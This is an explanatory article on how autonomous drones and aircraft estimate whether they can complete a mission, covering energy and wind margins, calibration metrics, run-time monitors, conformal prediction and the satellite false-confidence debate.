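# Can Autonomous Aircraft Reliably Judge Whether They Can Complete a Mission?

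## What it means for an aircraft to judge its own mission

An autonomous aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft flown moment to moment by its own software. Many are small electric drones that carry parcels, photograph terrain or search for missing people. On some of them, the software also estimates mission feasibility, which is whether the aircraft, in its present condition and surroundings, can complete a given mission within stated limits. This estimate is the aircraft's self-assessment, and the software uses it to accept, refuse or abandon the mission. "Judging" here means only that a program takes in measurements and a description of the mission and outputs a probability or a yes or no.

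Suppose a dispatcher offers a delivery drone a parcel for a customer 8 km away, and the forecast is for a 6 m/s headwind on the outbound flight. *Energy-Aware Wind-Resilient Routing for Truck-Assisted Multi-UAV Delivery under Wind Uncertainty* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a small drone that flies at an airspeed of 12 m/s, draws 180 W in cruise and has a 100 Wh battery, including a 10 Wh emergency reserve. In still air, the round trip would take 67 Wh. In the forecast wind, the drone's ground speed is only 6 m/s on the way out and 18 m/s on the way back. The trip then takes 89 Wh, because the slow leg adds more flying time than the fast leg saves. That leaves 11 Wh, just above the reserve, so the drone can accept the parcel. But if the wind turns out to be 7 m/s, the same trip needs 101 Wh, more than the battery holds. These calculations use cruise power alone. The paper's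 full model adds terms for wind and payload, which would most likely reduce the margin further.

### Before, during and after the flight

Whether to take the parcel is one of three decisions the software has to make. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes self-assessment before, during and after a task. This division comes from a research call by the US Office of Naval Research.

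Before takeoff, the aircraft must judge whether to accept the mission. In a scheme by Frasca and colleagues, a robot's software stores, for each action, the conditions that must hold before and during it, its expected effect and its probability of success. For a plain sequence of actions, the software multiplies the probabilities. A delivery with five steps (takeoff, outbound flight, release, return and landing), each with a 99% chance of success, would have about a 95% chance overall. This assumes that the steps fail independently, which is doubtful for aircraft because a weak battery threatens both the outbound and return flights. For a basic action with no track record, the software assumes a probability of 0.5, which is more a placeholder than an estimate. Frasca and colleagues demonstrated the scheme on a small humanoid robot as a proof of concept.

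In flight, the aircraft must judge whether to continue. In *Robust Energy-Aware Routing for Air-Ground Cooperative Multi-UAV Delivery in Wind-Uncertain Environments*, an earlier paper from the group that produced the drone figures above, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that a drone observes wind only locally, so a route that was feasible at takeoff can become unsafe halfway. Their planner therefore checks before each new leg whether the remaining energy still covers a cautious return. In simulation, removing this check lowered the success rate from 92.4% to 74.6% and raised the failure rate from 3.5% to 19.1%.

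After the flight, or after each part of it, the software reports whether the job was done, but it cannot always confirm this. PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)*, a manual page for a widely used open-source autopilot, describes how the program handles an action such as opening a gripper. Where the hardware provides sensor feedback, the autopilot can use it to confirm the action. Otherwise, the mission moves to the next item when a timer runs out, whether or not the parcel has dropped. A wrong report can also distort later predictions, because any system that updates its success rates from experience will count the failed delivery as a success.

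### What feasibility depends on

Whether the parcel arrives and the drone returns depends on seven factors. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* shows roughly how much an ordinary drone can measure, although several of the checks it describes need extra hardware or are off by default.

| Factor | What the aircraft can observe | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Charge level and current drawn | Capacity lost to age, unless something measures it |
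| Weather | Wind at its own position | Wind further along the route, or in ten minutes |
| Payload | Extra motor power once airborne | A wrong weight on the order, before liftoff |
| Condition of the aircraft | Abnormal motor current, tilt or loss of height | Wear that has not yet changed any reading |
| Sensing | Disagreement between two satellite receivers | An error that both receivers share |
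| Airspace | Stored boundaries, and traffic that broadcasts its position | Traffic that broadcasts nothing |
| The task itself | Release of the parcel, given a sensor | A wrong address, or a dog in the garden |

In the energy row, state of charge is often mistaken for a measure of how much energy the battery holds. It is the share of the battery's present capacity that is still available, while state of health compares that capacity with the capacity when new. A battery that held 100 Wh when new and is now at 80% state of health still shows 100% charge when full, but holds only 80 Wh. With that battery, the drone in the example cannot make the trip even in the forecast wind.

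In autopilot manuals, "feasible" has a narrower meaning. Before a mission starts, PX4 checks, for instance, that the plan does not cross a forbidden boundary and that it contains a takeoff and a landing where the operator requires them. The manual's list of the most important checks does not include an estimate of the energy the route would need, and a plan can pass even if the aircraft cannot complete it.

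No list of checks could be complete. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) divides the influences on an autonomous system into those its designers considered and those they did not. The paper argues that a program testing every design assumption could easily grow more complex than the program it checks.

### Fixed rules, physical models and learned estimates

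The simplest self-assessment is a fixed rule such as "fly only above 80% charge". This rule takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it ignores the mission. At 81% charge, the drone in the example would accept the 8 km delivery into the wind and run out of energy. This is a false acceptance, which means taking on or continuing a mission that the aircraft cannot complete. At 60% charge, the drone would refuse a delivery to a customer 1 km away in still air, even though the round trip would use only about 8 Wh. This is a false refusal, which means declining or abandoning a mission that the aircraft could have completed.

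Fixed rules are nevertheless in use. Under a manual from the delivery company DroneUp, the aircraft starts its return when 30% of its energy remains, wherever it is. For the small drone above, 30% is 30 Wh, but the flight home from 8 km takes 33 Wh in still air.

A physical model replaces the threshold with a calculation, like the one that opened this section. PX4 has a simple version for the return flight, which estimates the time needed to get home, adds a safety margin, and turns the aircraft back when the battery's remaining flight time falls to that total. This is better than a fixed percentage as long as the inputs exist. But the battery's capacity is not set by default, and until someone enters it, the autopilot may have no estimate of remaining flight time. Without that estimate, the distance-aware return never triggers, the operator gets no warning, and only the fixed battery level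 protects the aircraft.

A learned self-assessment starts from mission records instead of equations. Each record gives a mission's conditions and outcome. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program compares the formula's output with the recorded outcomes, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. In a neural network, the formula has layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. The final output can be a single number, the probability that the mission will succeed.

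Crashing real aircraft is expensive, so designers often take their examples from a simulator, a program that computes step by step how an aircraft would move and drain its battery in a given wind with a given load. One simulated mission from start to finish is called a rollout. Designers can also use a simulator to forecast directly, by running a thousand rollouts with slightly different winds and counting how often the aircraft gets home.

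A learned model can pick up effects for which nobody wrote an equation, such as the way a particular airframe behaves near tall buildings. But it can fail on missions that are out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data. It will still output a number for such a mission, and there may be no sign that the number is a guess. Physical models fail in a related way when their assumptions don't hold, but an engineer can at least read those assumptions.

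### Chance and ignorance

When an aircraft's software states a 90% chance of completing a mission, the remaining doubt can have two different sources. Gusts may vary so much between flights that one trip in ten fails whatever anyone knows beforehand. Or this particular battery may be either sound or worn out, and the software cannot tell which. Researchers call chance variation aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, and ignorance epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) shows that the boundary between them can move, since a coin toss counts as chance only until someone measures the coin's physical state precisely enough to predict how it will land.

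An operator can resolve uncertainty about the battery by testing its capacity, but can only prepare for gusts by holding energy in reserve. Li and colleagues' model explicitly allows for ignorance by treating the wind estimate as late and imprecise. It bounds the error by a radius that depends partly on the time since the last good update, and rejects a leg if the crosswind plus this radius exceeds 75% of the drone's airspeed, here 9 m/s. Its energy reserve also grows with uncertainty about wind and battery charge.

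*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that machine-learning researchers use the two categories for too many different quantities, and proposes starting from the decision and its losses instead. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds another kind of uncertainty, about whether the model contains the right variables. For example, a model that includes only wind, payload and charge cannot account for ice on the propellers, even with more wind data.

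### When to accept

Reducing false acceptances tends to increase false refusals, and vice versa. Li and colleagues show this trade-off in simulations that compare several planners for drones with half the usual energy budget.

| Planner | Delivered and returned | Delivered, but return requirement not met | Failed | Aborted safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route fixed at takeoff | 57.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.4% |
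| Replans, no return check | 57.9% | 40.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Replans, with return check | 66.2% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 30.2% |

The planner with a fixed route never failed outright, but it gave up on many missions. Some of these were probably false refusals, since a better planner completed more missions under the same conditions. The planner without a return check never gave up, but in two out of five missions it delivered the parcel without ensuring that the aircraft could return.

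Outside a simulator, false refusals are hard to count because nobody sees how a refused flight would have ended. But an aircraft that keeps refusing easy jobs can lead people to switch it off or under-use it. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, use the term "disuse" for this response to autonomous systems.

The balance between the two errors depends on the stakes. Let a completed mission be worth B, let a failure cost L, and let refusal count as zero. If the probability of success is p, accepting is worth on average

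pB − (1 − p)L.

This is greater than zero when p exceeds the acceptance threshold, L/(B + L). With B = 1 and L = 19, the threshold is 0.95. When L is no greater than B, it is 0.5 or lower. The stakes can change within a single flight. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (2024) notes that a reconnaissance drone may risk little more than wasted fuel while scanning an area, but much more while tracking a specific entity. Safety rules and the law should determine who sets B and L.

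If the software states a probability of 0.97, the mission clears the threshold, with an expected gain of 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = +0.40. But if the true probability is 0.90, the average result is 0.90 − 0.10 × 19 = −1.0. An error of seven percentage points has turned an expected profit into an average loss of one delivery's value per mission. This is false confidence, a self-assessment that overstates the chance of success, and the rule does not prevent it. The same threshold appears in research on language models, which are programs that generate text and can either answer a question or abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) observes that such a rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success.

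A good estimate also doesn't help if the aircraft fails to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers step by step. The language models' stated confidence stayed much the same, which is correct because a higher penalty does not change the odds of being right. But the models kept answering hard questions when abstaining would have scored better. An aircraft needs both a sound probability and a decision rule that acts on it.

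The two-outcome formula undervalues an aircraft that can abort safely in flight. In the test where Li and colleagues removed the return check, the complete planner succeeded in 92.4% of missions, aborted 4.1% and failed in 3.5%. With L = 19, the service should not fly at all if every abort counts as a failure. If a safe abort counts as no loss, each mission is worth 0.924 − 0.035 × 19, or about +0.26. An operator can therefore accept a lower chance of completion before takeoff if the aircraft's judgement in flight is dependable.

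A reliable self-assessment meets a stricter standard than being usually right. It must be accurate enough for the stakes and in the conditions the aircraft actually meets, and someone must have evidence of this from outside the software. The stakes matter because an error that hardly matters at a threshold of 0.5 may be ruinous at 0.95. Outside evidence is needed because, as Israelsen and colleagues stress, high self-confidence by itself is no evidence that the confidence is valid. The usual evidence is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and it takes many flights to gather. Even if every mission succeeds, it takes 59 of them to rule out, at the customary 95% confidence level, a true success rate of 0.95 or less. If all 59 took place in summer, they are weak evidence for January, because DroneUp lists cold weather among the causes of low energy.

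## How false confidence is measured and detected

Engineers can measure calibration only on missions whose outcomes they know. Israelsen and colleagues observe that every evaluation of an autonomous system's competence ultimately compares expected outcomes with actual ones. The test missions must include some that the aircraft would normally refuse. If the aircraft flies those missions only in a simulator, the result holds only for the simulator.

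### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

Suppose a drone's software gives each of 1,000 test missions a 0.99, 0.90 or 0.60 probability of success. The drone then flies all of them.

| Stated probability | Missions | Successes | Observed frequency | Share accepted, down to this rating | Failure rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 480 | 0.96 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 255 | 0.85 | 80% | 8.1% |
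| 0.60 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 100% | 13.5% |

A calibration curve plots the observed frequency of mission success against the stated probability. If the software is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal, such as those at 0.99 and 0.90 here, indicate false confidence. The point at 0.60 lies above the diagonal because the software was too cautious. Real software outputs many probabilities, so engineers sort the missions into bins by stated probability, such as 0.90 to 0.95, and plot one point per bin.

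The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. With n missions in total, n_b missions in bin b, a mean stated probability s_b and an observed frequency o_b,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |s_b − o_b|.

In the example, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.04. Because the formula uses absolute values, excessive caution counts as much as false confidence. Counting only the bins where the software overstated its chances gives 0.03. Software that rates every mission at 0.865, the overall success rate, has an ECE of zero even though it does not distinguish easy missions from hard ones.

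The Brier score avoids this by scoring each mission separately. With a stated probability p_i, and an outcome y_i of 1 for success and 0 for failure,

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)².

The software in the table scores 0.105, and the constant rating of 0.865 scores 0.117, where lower is better. If a mission's true probability of success is q and the software gives p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is due to chance. The first is zero only when p equals q, so overstating the odds never improves the average score.

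The last two columns of the table are points on a risk-coverage curve. For each possible acceptance threshold t, the curve shows

coverage(t) = missions accepted / missions offered

risk(t) = failures among accepted missions / missions accepted.

An operator can use the curve to see how many missions it would have to decline to reach a lower failure rate. The curve depends only on how the software ranks missions. If the software had stated probabilities of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.98 instead, the curve would be identical but the false confidence would be much worse, so an operator also needs the calibration curve.

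### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of missions that the software correctly classifies as feasible or infeasible, is easier to report than any of these measures, but it is a poor guide to safety. If 100 of 1,000 offered missions are infeasible, an assessor with 97% accuracy makes 30 errors. If it errs at the same rate in both groups, it accepts 873 feasible missions and 3 infeasible ones, so 0.3% of accepted missions fail. If all 30 errors are false acceptances, it accepts 930 missions and 3.2% of them fail. With the stakes used earlier, where a completed delivery counts as 1 and a failed one counts as −19, the total is 816 in the first case and 330 in the second. Accuracy becomes less informative as infeasible missions become rarer. If only 10 of 1,000 offered missions are infeasible, software that accepts all of them is 99% accurate.

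Calibration measures can mislead in a similar way, because they ignore what the operator does with the probability. Stating a 0.97 chance of success when the true chance is 0.90 adds only 0.005 to the average Brier score, but at an acceptance threshold of 0.95 it leads the operator to accept a mission with an expected loss. By contrast, none of the three errors in the table changes a decision at that threshold. The missions rated 0.99 succeed 96% of the time, so they are still worth accepting, and the others are rightly refused.

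*A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* builds a design procedure on this point. Its introductory example is a game in which a player holds $20 and can trade it for a closed box that contains either $100 or nothing. Opening the box pays on average if the chance of finding the money is above 20% (the paper's own figure of 25% subtracts the $20 stake twice), so an AI adviser's confidence has to be accurate near that point and can be badly wrong elsewhere. The procedure has five steps:

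1. List the methods that suit the task. If the model is already trained, only methods that adjust its output afterwards remain.
2. Choose a form of output that the decision-maker can use, such as a single probability, a range or a warning.
3. Compare the candidates on general measures such as the ECE and the Brier score.
4. Identify the settings that an engineer can tune, and state the decision costs that the tuning should reduce.
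5. Tune the method, and judge it by the average cost of the resulting decisions.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to adjust the software's probabilities after training. The software converts its probability p into z = ln(p/(1 − p)), divides z by a number T, and converts the result back to a probability. A T of 1.6 lowers 0.97 to 0.90. Developers usually choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit past outcomes, but in the decision-driven version they choose the T that leads to decisions with the smallest losses.

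The paper also gives the example of a reconnaissance drone that must either follow a vehicle or keep scanning. It assigns a cost of 50 to following a friendly military vehicle, 75 to following a civilian one, and 100 to scanning while an adversary's vehicle is in view. If the software estimates the chances at 30% friendly, 40% adversary and 30% civilian, following has an expected cost of 37.5 and scanning 40, so the drone follows. But if the true chances are 35%, 30% and 35%, following has an expected cost of 43.75 and scanning only 30. Overestimating the chance of an adversary by ten points has therefore led the drone to follow a vehicle that is 70% likely to be friendly or civilian. These costs are illustrative, and the paper acknowledges that real designers often don't know the costs or how a human decision-maker will react. A method tuned to one set of costs may also work poorly for another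 operator.

### What a record without failures proves

All these measures need data, and failures are rare in a good system. Suppose an aircraft has flown n missions without a failure. If its true failure rate is f and the missions are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

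Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the bound is about 3/n. After 25 clean missions, the exact bound is 11% and the approximation gives 12%. This record is too short to rule out a true success rate of 0.90 when the rating is 0.99, because an aircraft with a 0.90 success rate would complete 25 missions in a row 7% of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean missions, all under the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

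The gap between simulated and real evidence is often wide. In *RTK-Vision PPO for Autonomous Micro UAV Recovery on an Airborne Carrier* (2026), a small drone learns to land on a larger one in flight. It failed in 9 of 2,000 simulated episodes (0.45%), which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of just under 0.8%. Outdoors, it did not complete one of seven missions, which gives an upper bound of about 52%. The outdoor trials add very little support for the simulated failure rate, though they do not contradict it.

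### Ensembles and novelty detectors

An operator cannot wait for 3,000 outcomes before every decision, so several methods look for signs that a particular estimate is unreliable while the mission can still be refused or abandoned. Some of them work as a run-time monitor, a separate and usually simpler component that checks a complex one during flight and can trigger a safe fallback.

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting values. Their outputs tend to be similar where training records are plentiful, but spread apart where records are sparse and little constrains the models. *UASTHN* (2025) applies this to a drone that finds its position by matching thermal images to satellite pictures. It trains several networks and uses the standard deviation of their outputs to measure uncertainty from gaps in what they have learned. For mission feasibility,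 five models might give 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.62. The average is high, at 0.90, but the standard deviation of 0.14 is a reason to refuse the mission or ask a person.

Ensembles catch errors caused by sparse data but miss errors that all their members share. Five models trained on summer flights may all output 0.97 for a flight into icing conditions, and five models trained in the same faulty simulator will probably reproduce its fault. Running several networks also takes computing power that a small drone may not have. Monte Carlo dropout is a less demanding variant that runs a single network several times and switches off a random part of it on each pass.

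Novelty detection measures how far the current input lies from the training data, regardless of whether the models agree. Its simplest form is a range check. The runway-detection experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) covers aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with up to 10° of roll to either side. A range check would flag an aircraft 5 miles out, where the experiment offers no evidence of how well detection works. But a range check covers only the quantities on its list. The six in this experiment describe position and attitude, so an aircraft in fog could be within range on all of them.

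Learned detectors compare whole images or sensor records, and can react to differences that nobody listed. However, *A Decision-driven Methodology* warns that a detector designed for one kind of change may fail on another. It also describes a common baseline that treats an input as unfamiliar when the model's highest class probability is low. This baseline will miss an unfamiliar input if the model is falsely confident about it, which is the case that matters here. No detector of this type can respond to a difference that leaves its inputs unchanged, such as a worn battery on a drone that does not measure battery capacity.

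*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) tested RADD, a detector that combines rules extracted from flight data with a model that learns what normal flight looks like. A simulated drone flew the same loop of four waypoints, and the researchers added wind, engine faults and sensor faults. In strong wind, RADD detected 99.40% of anomalies in missions that the drone did not complete and 96.93% in missions that it did. An aircraft that abandoned its mission at every such alarm would therefore have given up flights that it could finish. RADD recognises unusual flight well, at least on one familiar route, but an operator would still have to learn which anomalies lead to failure.

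### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a margin with a stated probability. It works with any model, however poor. For the small delivery drone of the earlier examples, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Set aside n flights that played no part in training, here 99.
2. For each flight, calculate an error score. Here this is the energy used minus the energy predicted.
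3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, here 5%.
4. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here this is the 95th smallest, say 9 Wh.
5. Add that margin to every new prediction.

For the 8 km delivery into the wind, the drone predicts it will use 89 Wh, so the upper limit is 98 Wh. The drone rejects the delivery because only 90 Wh is available above the reserve.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new flight is exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that shuffling all 100 would not change their joint probability, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted list. It therefore falls within the first 95 with a probability of at least 95%. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) gives the general result, which also has an upper limit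 as long as no two scores are equal:

1 − α ≤ probability that the margin suffices ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Researchers have applied the method to several aviation tasks. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies it to runway detection in camera images. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses it to decide when to raise an alarm, so that the share of cases the monitor misses does not exceed a limit set by the user.

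Exchangeability is hard to satisfy. It fails if a drone is calibrated in a simulator and flown outdoors, or calibrated in July and flown in January. Even when it holds, the guarantee is only an average over all flights. If one day in six is windy, a margin that suffices on 99% of calm days and 75% of windy ones still reaches 95% overall. The guarantee also covers all offers together, not the accepted ones alone. If the drone accepts half of its offers and all the misses are among them, the miss rate for accepted offers is 10%.

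Small calibration sets are also a problem. With α at 5%, the procedure needs at least 19 flights, because with fewer the required position lies beyond the end of the list and no finite margin qualifies. With exactly 19, the margin is the largest of the 19 errors. There is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all of them fall in the lowest 90% of errors the drone will encounter, in which case the true coverage is below 90%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) confirms that the standard guarantee usually loses its relevance when data are scarce, and proposes a replacement.

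A statistical margin cannot protect an aircraft from an obstacle that its sensors never registered. *SCORE* (2026), a method for flying in enclosed spaces with poor visibility, enlarges each detected obstacle by a conformal margin, but its claimed coverage applies only to obstacles that are in view, unobstructed and within range. It combines several sensors so that one can detect obstacles that another misses.

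### Comparing predicted and sensed states

In flight, the aircraft can check its forecast against measurements. The software predicts where the aircraft should be and how much energy it should have used so far, subtracts each prediction from the measured value, and raises an alarm if the difference, called the residual, stays too large for too long.

On the 8 km delivery, the drone expects a 6 m/s headwind and a ground speed of 6 m/s, so after 400 seconds it should be 2.4 km out. If the wind is really 7 m/s, it has covered only 2.0 km. It has used 20 Wh, as predicted, so checking the battery alone would not reveal the problem. The 400 m shortfall reveals it while the drone still has 80 Wh and needs only about 5 Wh to fly home with the wind behind it.

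*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a residual check from satellite navigation, where a receiver with more signals than it needs can test whether they all fit one position. In the landing system, a network locates points on the runway in a camera image and estimates how uncertain each location is. The check then detects and rejects faulty outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* describes similar consistency checks for object detectors, such as looking for objects that appear and disappear between frames. These checks need expert knowledge of the task, and each tends to suit only one application.

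The drone that lands on a larger drone shows both the value and the limits of checking in flight. In its one incomplete outdoor mission, the lighting hid the landing marker for a long period, and the drone arrived over the deck with high sideways speed. A safety gate prevented a bad landing by pausing the descent, and the trial ended before contact. A check of this kind responds only after something has gone wrong, which may be too late if a motor fails suddenly. It also misses any error that affects both prediction and measurement. If a false satellite signal feeds both, the residual between them can stay near zero while the aircraft drifts off course.

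### When worse data make a danger look smaller

The methods described so far all treat false confidence as a fault of a particular model or dataset. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017; journal version 2019), Balch, Martin and Ferson argue that false confidence can also come from expressing ignorance as a probability. They study close passes between two objects in orbit (conjunctions), but the mathematics also applies to aircraft.

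Suppose that the best estimate of the miss distance is zero, that the objects collide if they pass within 10 m, and that the error along a single line follows a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 10 m, the computed probability of collision is 0.68. With a standard deviation of 100 m, it is 0.08. The best estimate is still a direct hit, but worse tracking has raised the computed chance of safety from 32% to 92%. Engineers call this effect probability dilution. The same total probability is spread over a wider range, so less of it falls within the 10 m collision distance.

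Real conjunction analysis uses two dimensions, where the effect is stronger. If the uncertainty is ten times the objects' combined radius, the analyst will always calculate at least 99.5% confidence in safety, regardless of the tracking data. Balch and colleagues write that the ratio is typically above ten, because the uncertainty is usually hundreds of metres and satellites are only metres across.

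Operators can compensate by reacting to very small probabilities, but no single threshold works for all data. Balch and colleagues examined a collision probability threshold of 0.00044, which NASA analysts used for high-risk events. At a ratio of 10, analysts using this threshold would identify 91.2% of impending head-on collisions. At a ratio of 20 they would identify 64.8%, and above about 34 they would identify none.

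The theorem generalises this. For any true value of an unknown quantity, and any level of belief and frequency below 100%, some false statement will receive at least that much belief at least that often. The proof uses a small region around the true value. If the probability density has a finite peak, the region can be made small enough to hold almost no probability. The false statement that the value lies outside the region then receives nearly all of the probability.

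Balch and colleagues accept that one must check case by case whether the affected statements matter in practice. Hardly anyone needs to know, for example, whether a distance is within a millimetre of 3.217 m. In *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, Carmichael and Williams (2018) find that the more extreme cases involve a non-linear function of several unknowns, such as the distance between two objects calculated from their coordinates.

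Whether poor data make a drone falsely confident depends largely on the shape of the danger. A mast, like a satellite, occupies a small region, so a drone that has lost precise positioning could calculate a low chance of hitting it simply because the drone could be anywhere. Running out of energy is different, because every value above the limit means failure. If a trip is expected to need 80 Wh and 90 Wh are available, the computed risk of running out correctly rises from 2% to 31% as the standard deviation grows from 5 to 20 Wh. If the expected need is 95 Wh, worse data raise the computed chance of success, but never above 50%, far below a threshold of 0.95.

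Statisticians have disputed what the theorem proves about probability itself. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) attribute false confidence to the particular calculation used, which is usually Bayesian. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, an assumption about what is likely before any data arrive, and updates it with the data. Here the prior treats all positions as equally likely. Their alternative is a confidence distribution, which is constructed so that its intervals contain the true value as often as claimed. They simulated two satellites that only just collide, with a combined radius of 2.00 and a true distance of 1.99. As the noise increased, confidence in a miss rose under the Bayesian method, while the confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of the datasets. For a single observed distance of 5.00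 with a standard deviation of 2.50, the Bayesian method gives a collision probability of just under 5%, and the confidence distribution gives 22% confidence in a collision.

Lee and Lee (2023), in *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*, report that Martin and co-authors argued in a 2021 reply that the theorem also applies to confidence distributions. Lee and Lee reject this for the satellite problem. In their analysis, the confidence distribution can assign a lump of confidence to a distance of exactly zero, which seems odd but keeps its stated coverage correct.

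In *Space Oddity?*, Elkantassi and Davison (2021) argue that dilution is not a paradox. Given the true paths, the probability of collision is either 0 or 1. Analysts only compute an estimate of it, and dilution is how that estimate behaves when data are noisy. Elkantassi and Davison agree that the estimate tends to be too low, because random errors in two dimensions make objects appear further apart than they are. They recommend estimating the miss distance directly, with a range of uncertainty, and comparing it with a safe distance. A drone could use the same method to judge its clearance from a mast.

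NASA analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman replied in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* with an argument about operational burden. They accept that a low diluted probability does not prove safety. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park, where they are probably not side by side but nobody has checked. They still recommend treating a diluted probability like any other, because about 95% of the debris that could destroy a satellite is too small to track, so operators already accept most of the risk, and every manoeuvre has its own risks. In their test on past data for twelve spacecraft, 33 diluted cases required action under the usual rule one day before the closest approach. This rose to 75 under a rule based on the highest probability consistent with better tracking, and to 335 under the method that Balch and colleagues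 favour.

*Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, a later paper by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, describes the computed collision probability as a degree of belief that may not match the long-run frequency of collisions. It calculates that the usual rule would detect an average of 71%, 39% and 70% of real impending collisions with tracked objects for three missions. An alternative test assumes a collision and declares the pass safe only if the data strongly contradict that assumption. This test could detect 99.99% of collisions, but it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres.

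The choice between these rules is again a tradeoff between false acceptances and false refusals, and it depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. A satellite already in orbit will still go through the encounter, whereas a parcel drone that hasn't taken off can stay on the ground. The case for requiring positive evidence of safety is therefore much stronger for a drone before takeoff than for NASA.

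## A reconnaissance aircraft that scores its own chances

Simulating a mission many times is one way to gather evidence before takeoff. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) do this for a small reconnaissance aircraft in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*. They point out that soldiers need only ten days of training to operate the Raven, a portable aircraft of this kind, and may not know how it handles bad weather. Their software simulates the mission 25 times and converts the results into a score from −1 to +1 for each outcome that matters to the operator. The group's earlier work, from 2022, scored only how well the aircraft could hold a given altitude and keep its sensor on a single target zone.

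### The aircraft and its task

The aircraft is simulated in Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator. It is a fixed-wing model with a mass of 2.6 kg and a wingspan of 2.6 m. It has 60 seconds to visit up to six targets, and passing within 25 m of a target counts as a visit. Every flight starts at the same point with a full battery, but with a random heading and forward speed of up to 30 m/s. One experiment has calm air, and the other has a constant wind of 7 m/s across the whole area.

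A real Raven can fly for more than an hour, but Conlon and colleagues chose a one-minute mission to keep the training manageable, and set the battery to last about 60 seconds at full thrust. They scored the charge left at the end, the time to the first target and the number of targets visited. They did not score whether the aircraft survived, so a flight that visited three targets and then crashed would still be credited with all three.

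### How the software flies the aircraft

To plan a flight, the software uses a world model, a learned program that takes the aircraft's current state and a control input and predicts the state one second later. The state consists of 18 numbers, including position, speed, attitude, wind and battery charge. To collect training data, Conlon and colleagues flew the simulated aircraft 40,000 times with random control inputs, for a total of 667 hours, and recorded its state once a second.

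The world model is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step of a sequence to the next. It is trained to minimise the average error of its predictions, which run up to ten seconds ahead in one-second steps. The paper calls the model probabilistic, but the training it describes produces a single predicted state at each step rather than a range of possible states.

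In flight, the software repeats the following steps every second:

1. Generate many random sequences of control inputs.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence would take the aircraft.
3. Score each predicted path with a reward function.
4. Apply the first input of the best sequence, then observe the new state.

The reward function gives 10 points for each new target and subtracts 0.01 for every second at ground level. It also adds 0.004 per second for battery charge, but the amount is the same at 90% charge as at 10%, so it does not reward saving energy.

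The wind is constant within each experiment, so the rollouts differ only because of their random starts and the random search for control inputs.

### From 25 rollouts to one score

An earlier version of the method scored the total reward of each rollout. To use it, operators had to understand the reward function well enough to say what total they would accept. The generalized outcome assessment (GOA) works with outcomes they can name, such as "at least 3 targets". The software sorts the possible outcomes into classes numbered from worst to best, and the operator chooses the lowest acceptable class, z\*. If P(z) is the share of rollouts that end in class z, then

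U = Σ (z − z\* + 1) × P(z), over all z ≥ z\*

L = Σ (z\* − z) × P(z), over all z < z\*

GOA = (U − L) / (U + L).

U measures how far the acceptable rollouts exceed the minimum, with 1 added so that a rollout that just meets it still counts. L measures how far the unacceptable rollouts fall short. GOA is +1 if every rollout meets the minimum and −1 if none does. Conlon and colleagues expect operators to see a verbal label instead of the number. A score above 0.5 is labeled "very good", 0.2 to 0.5 "good", and near zero "fair".

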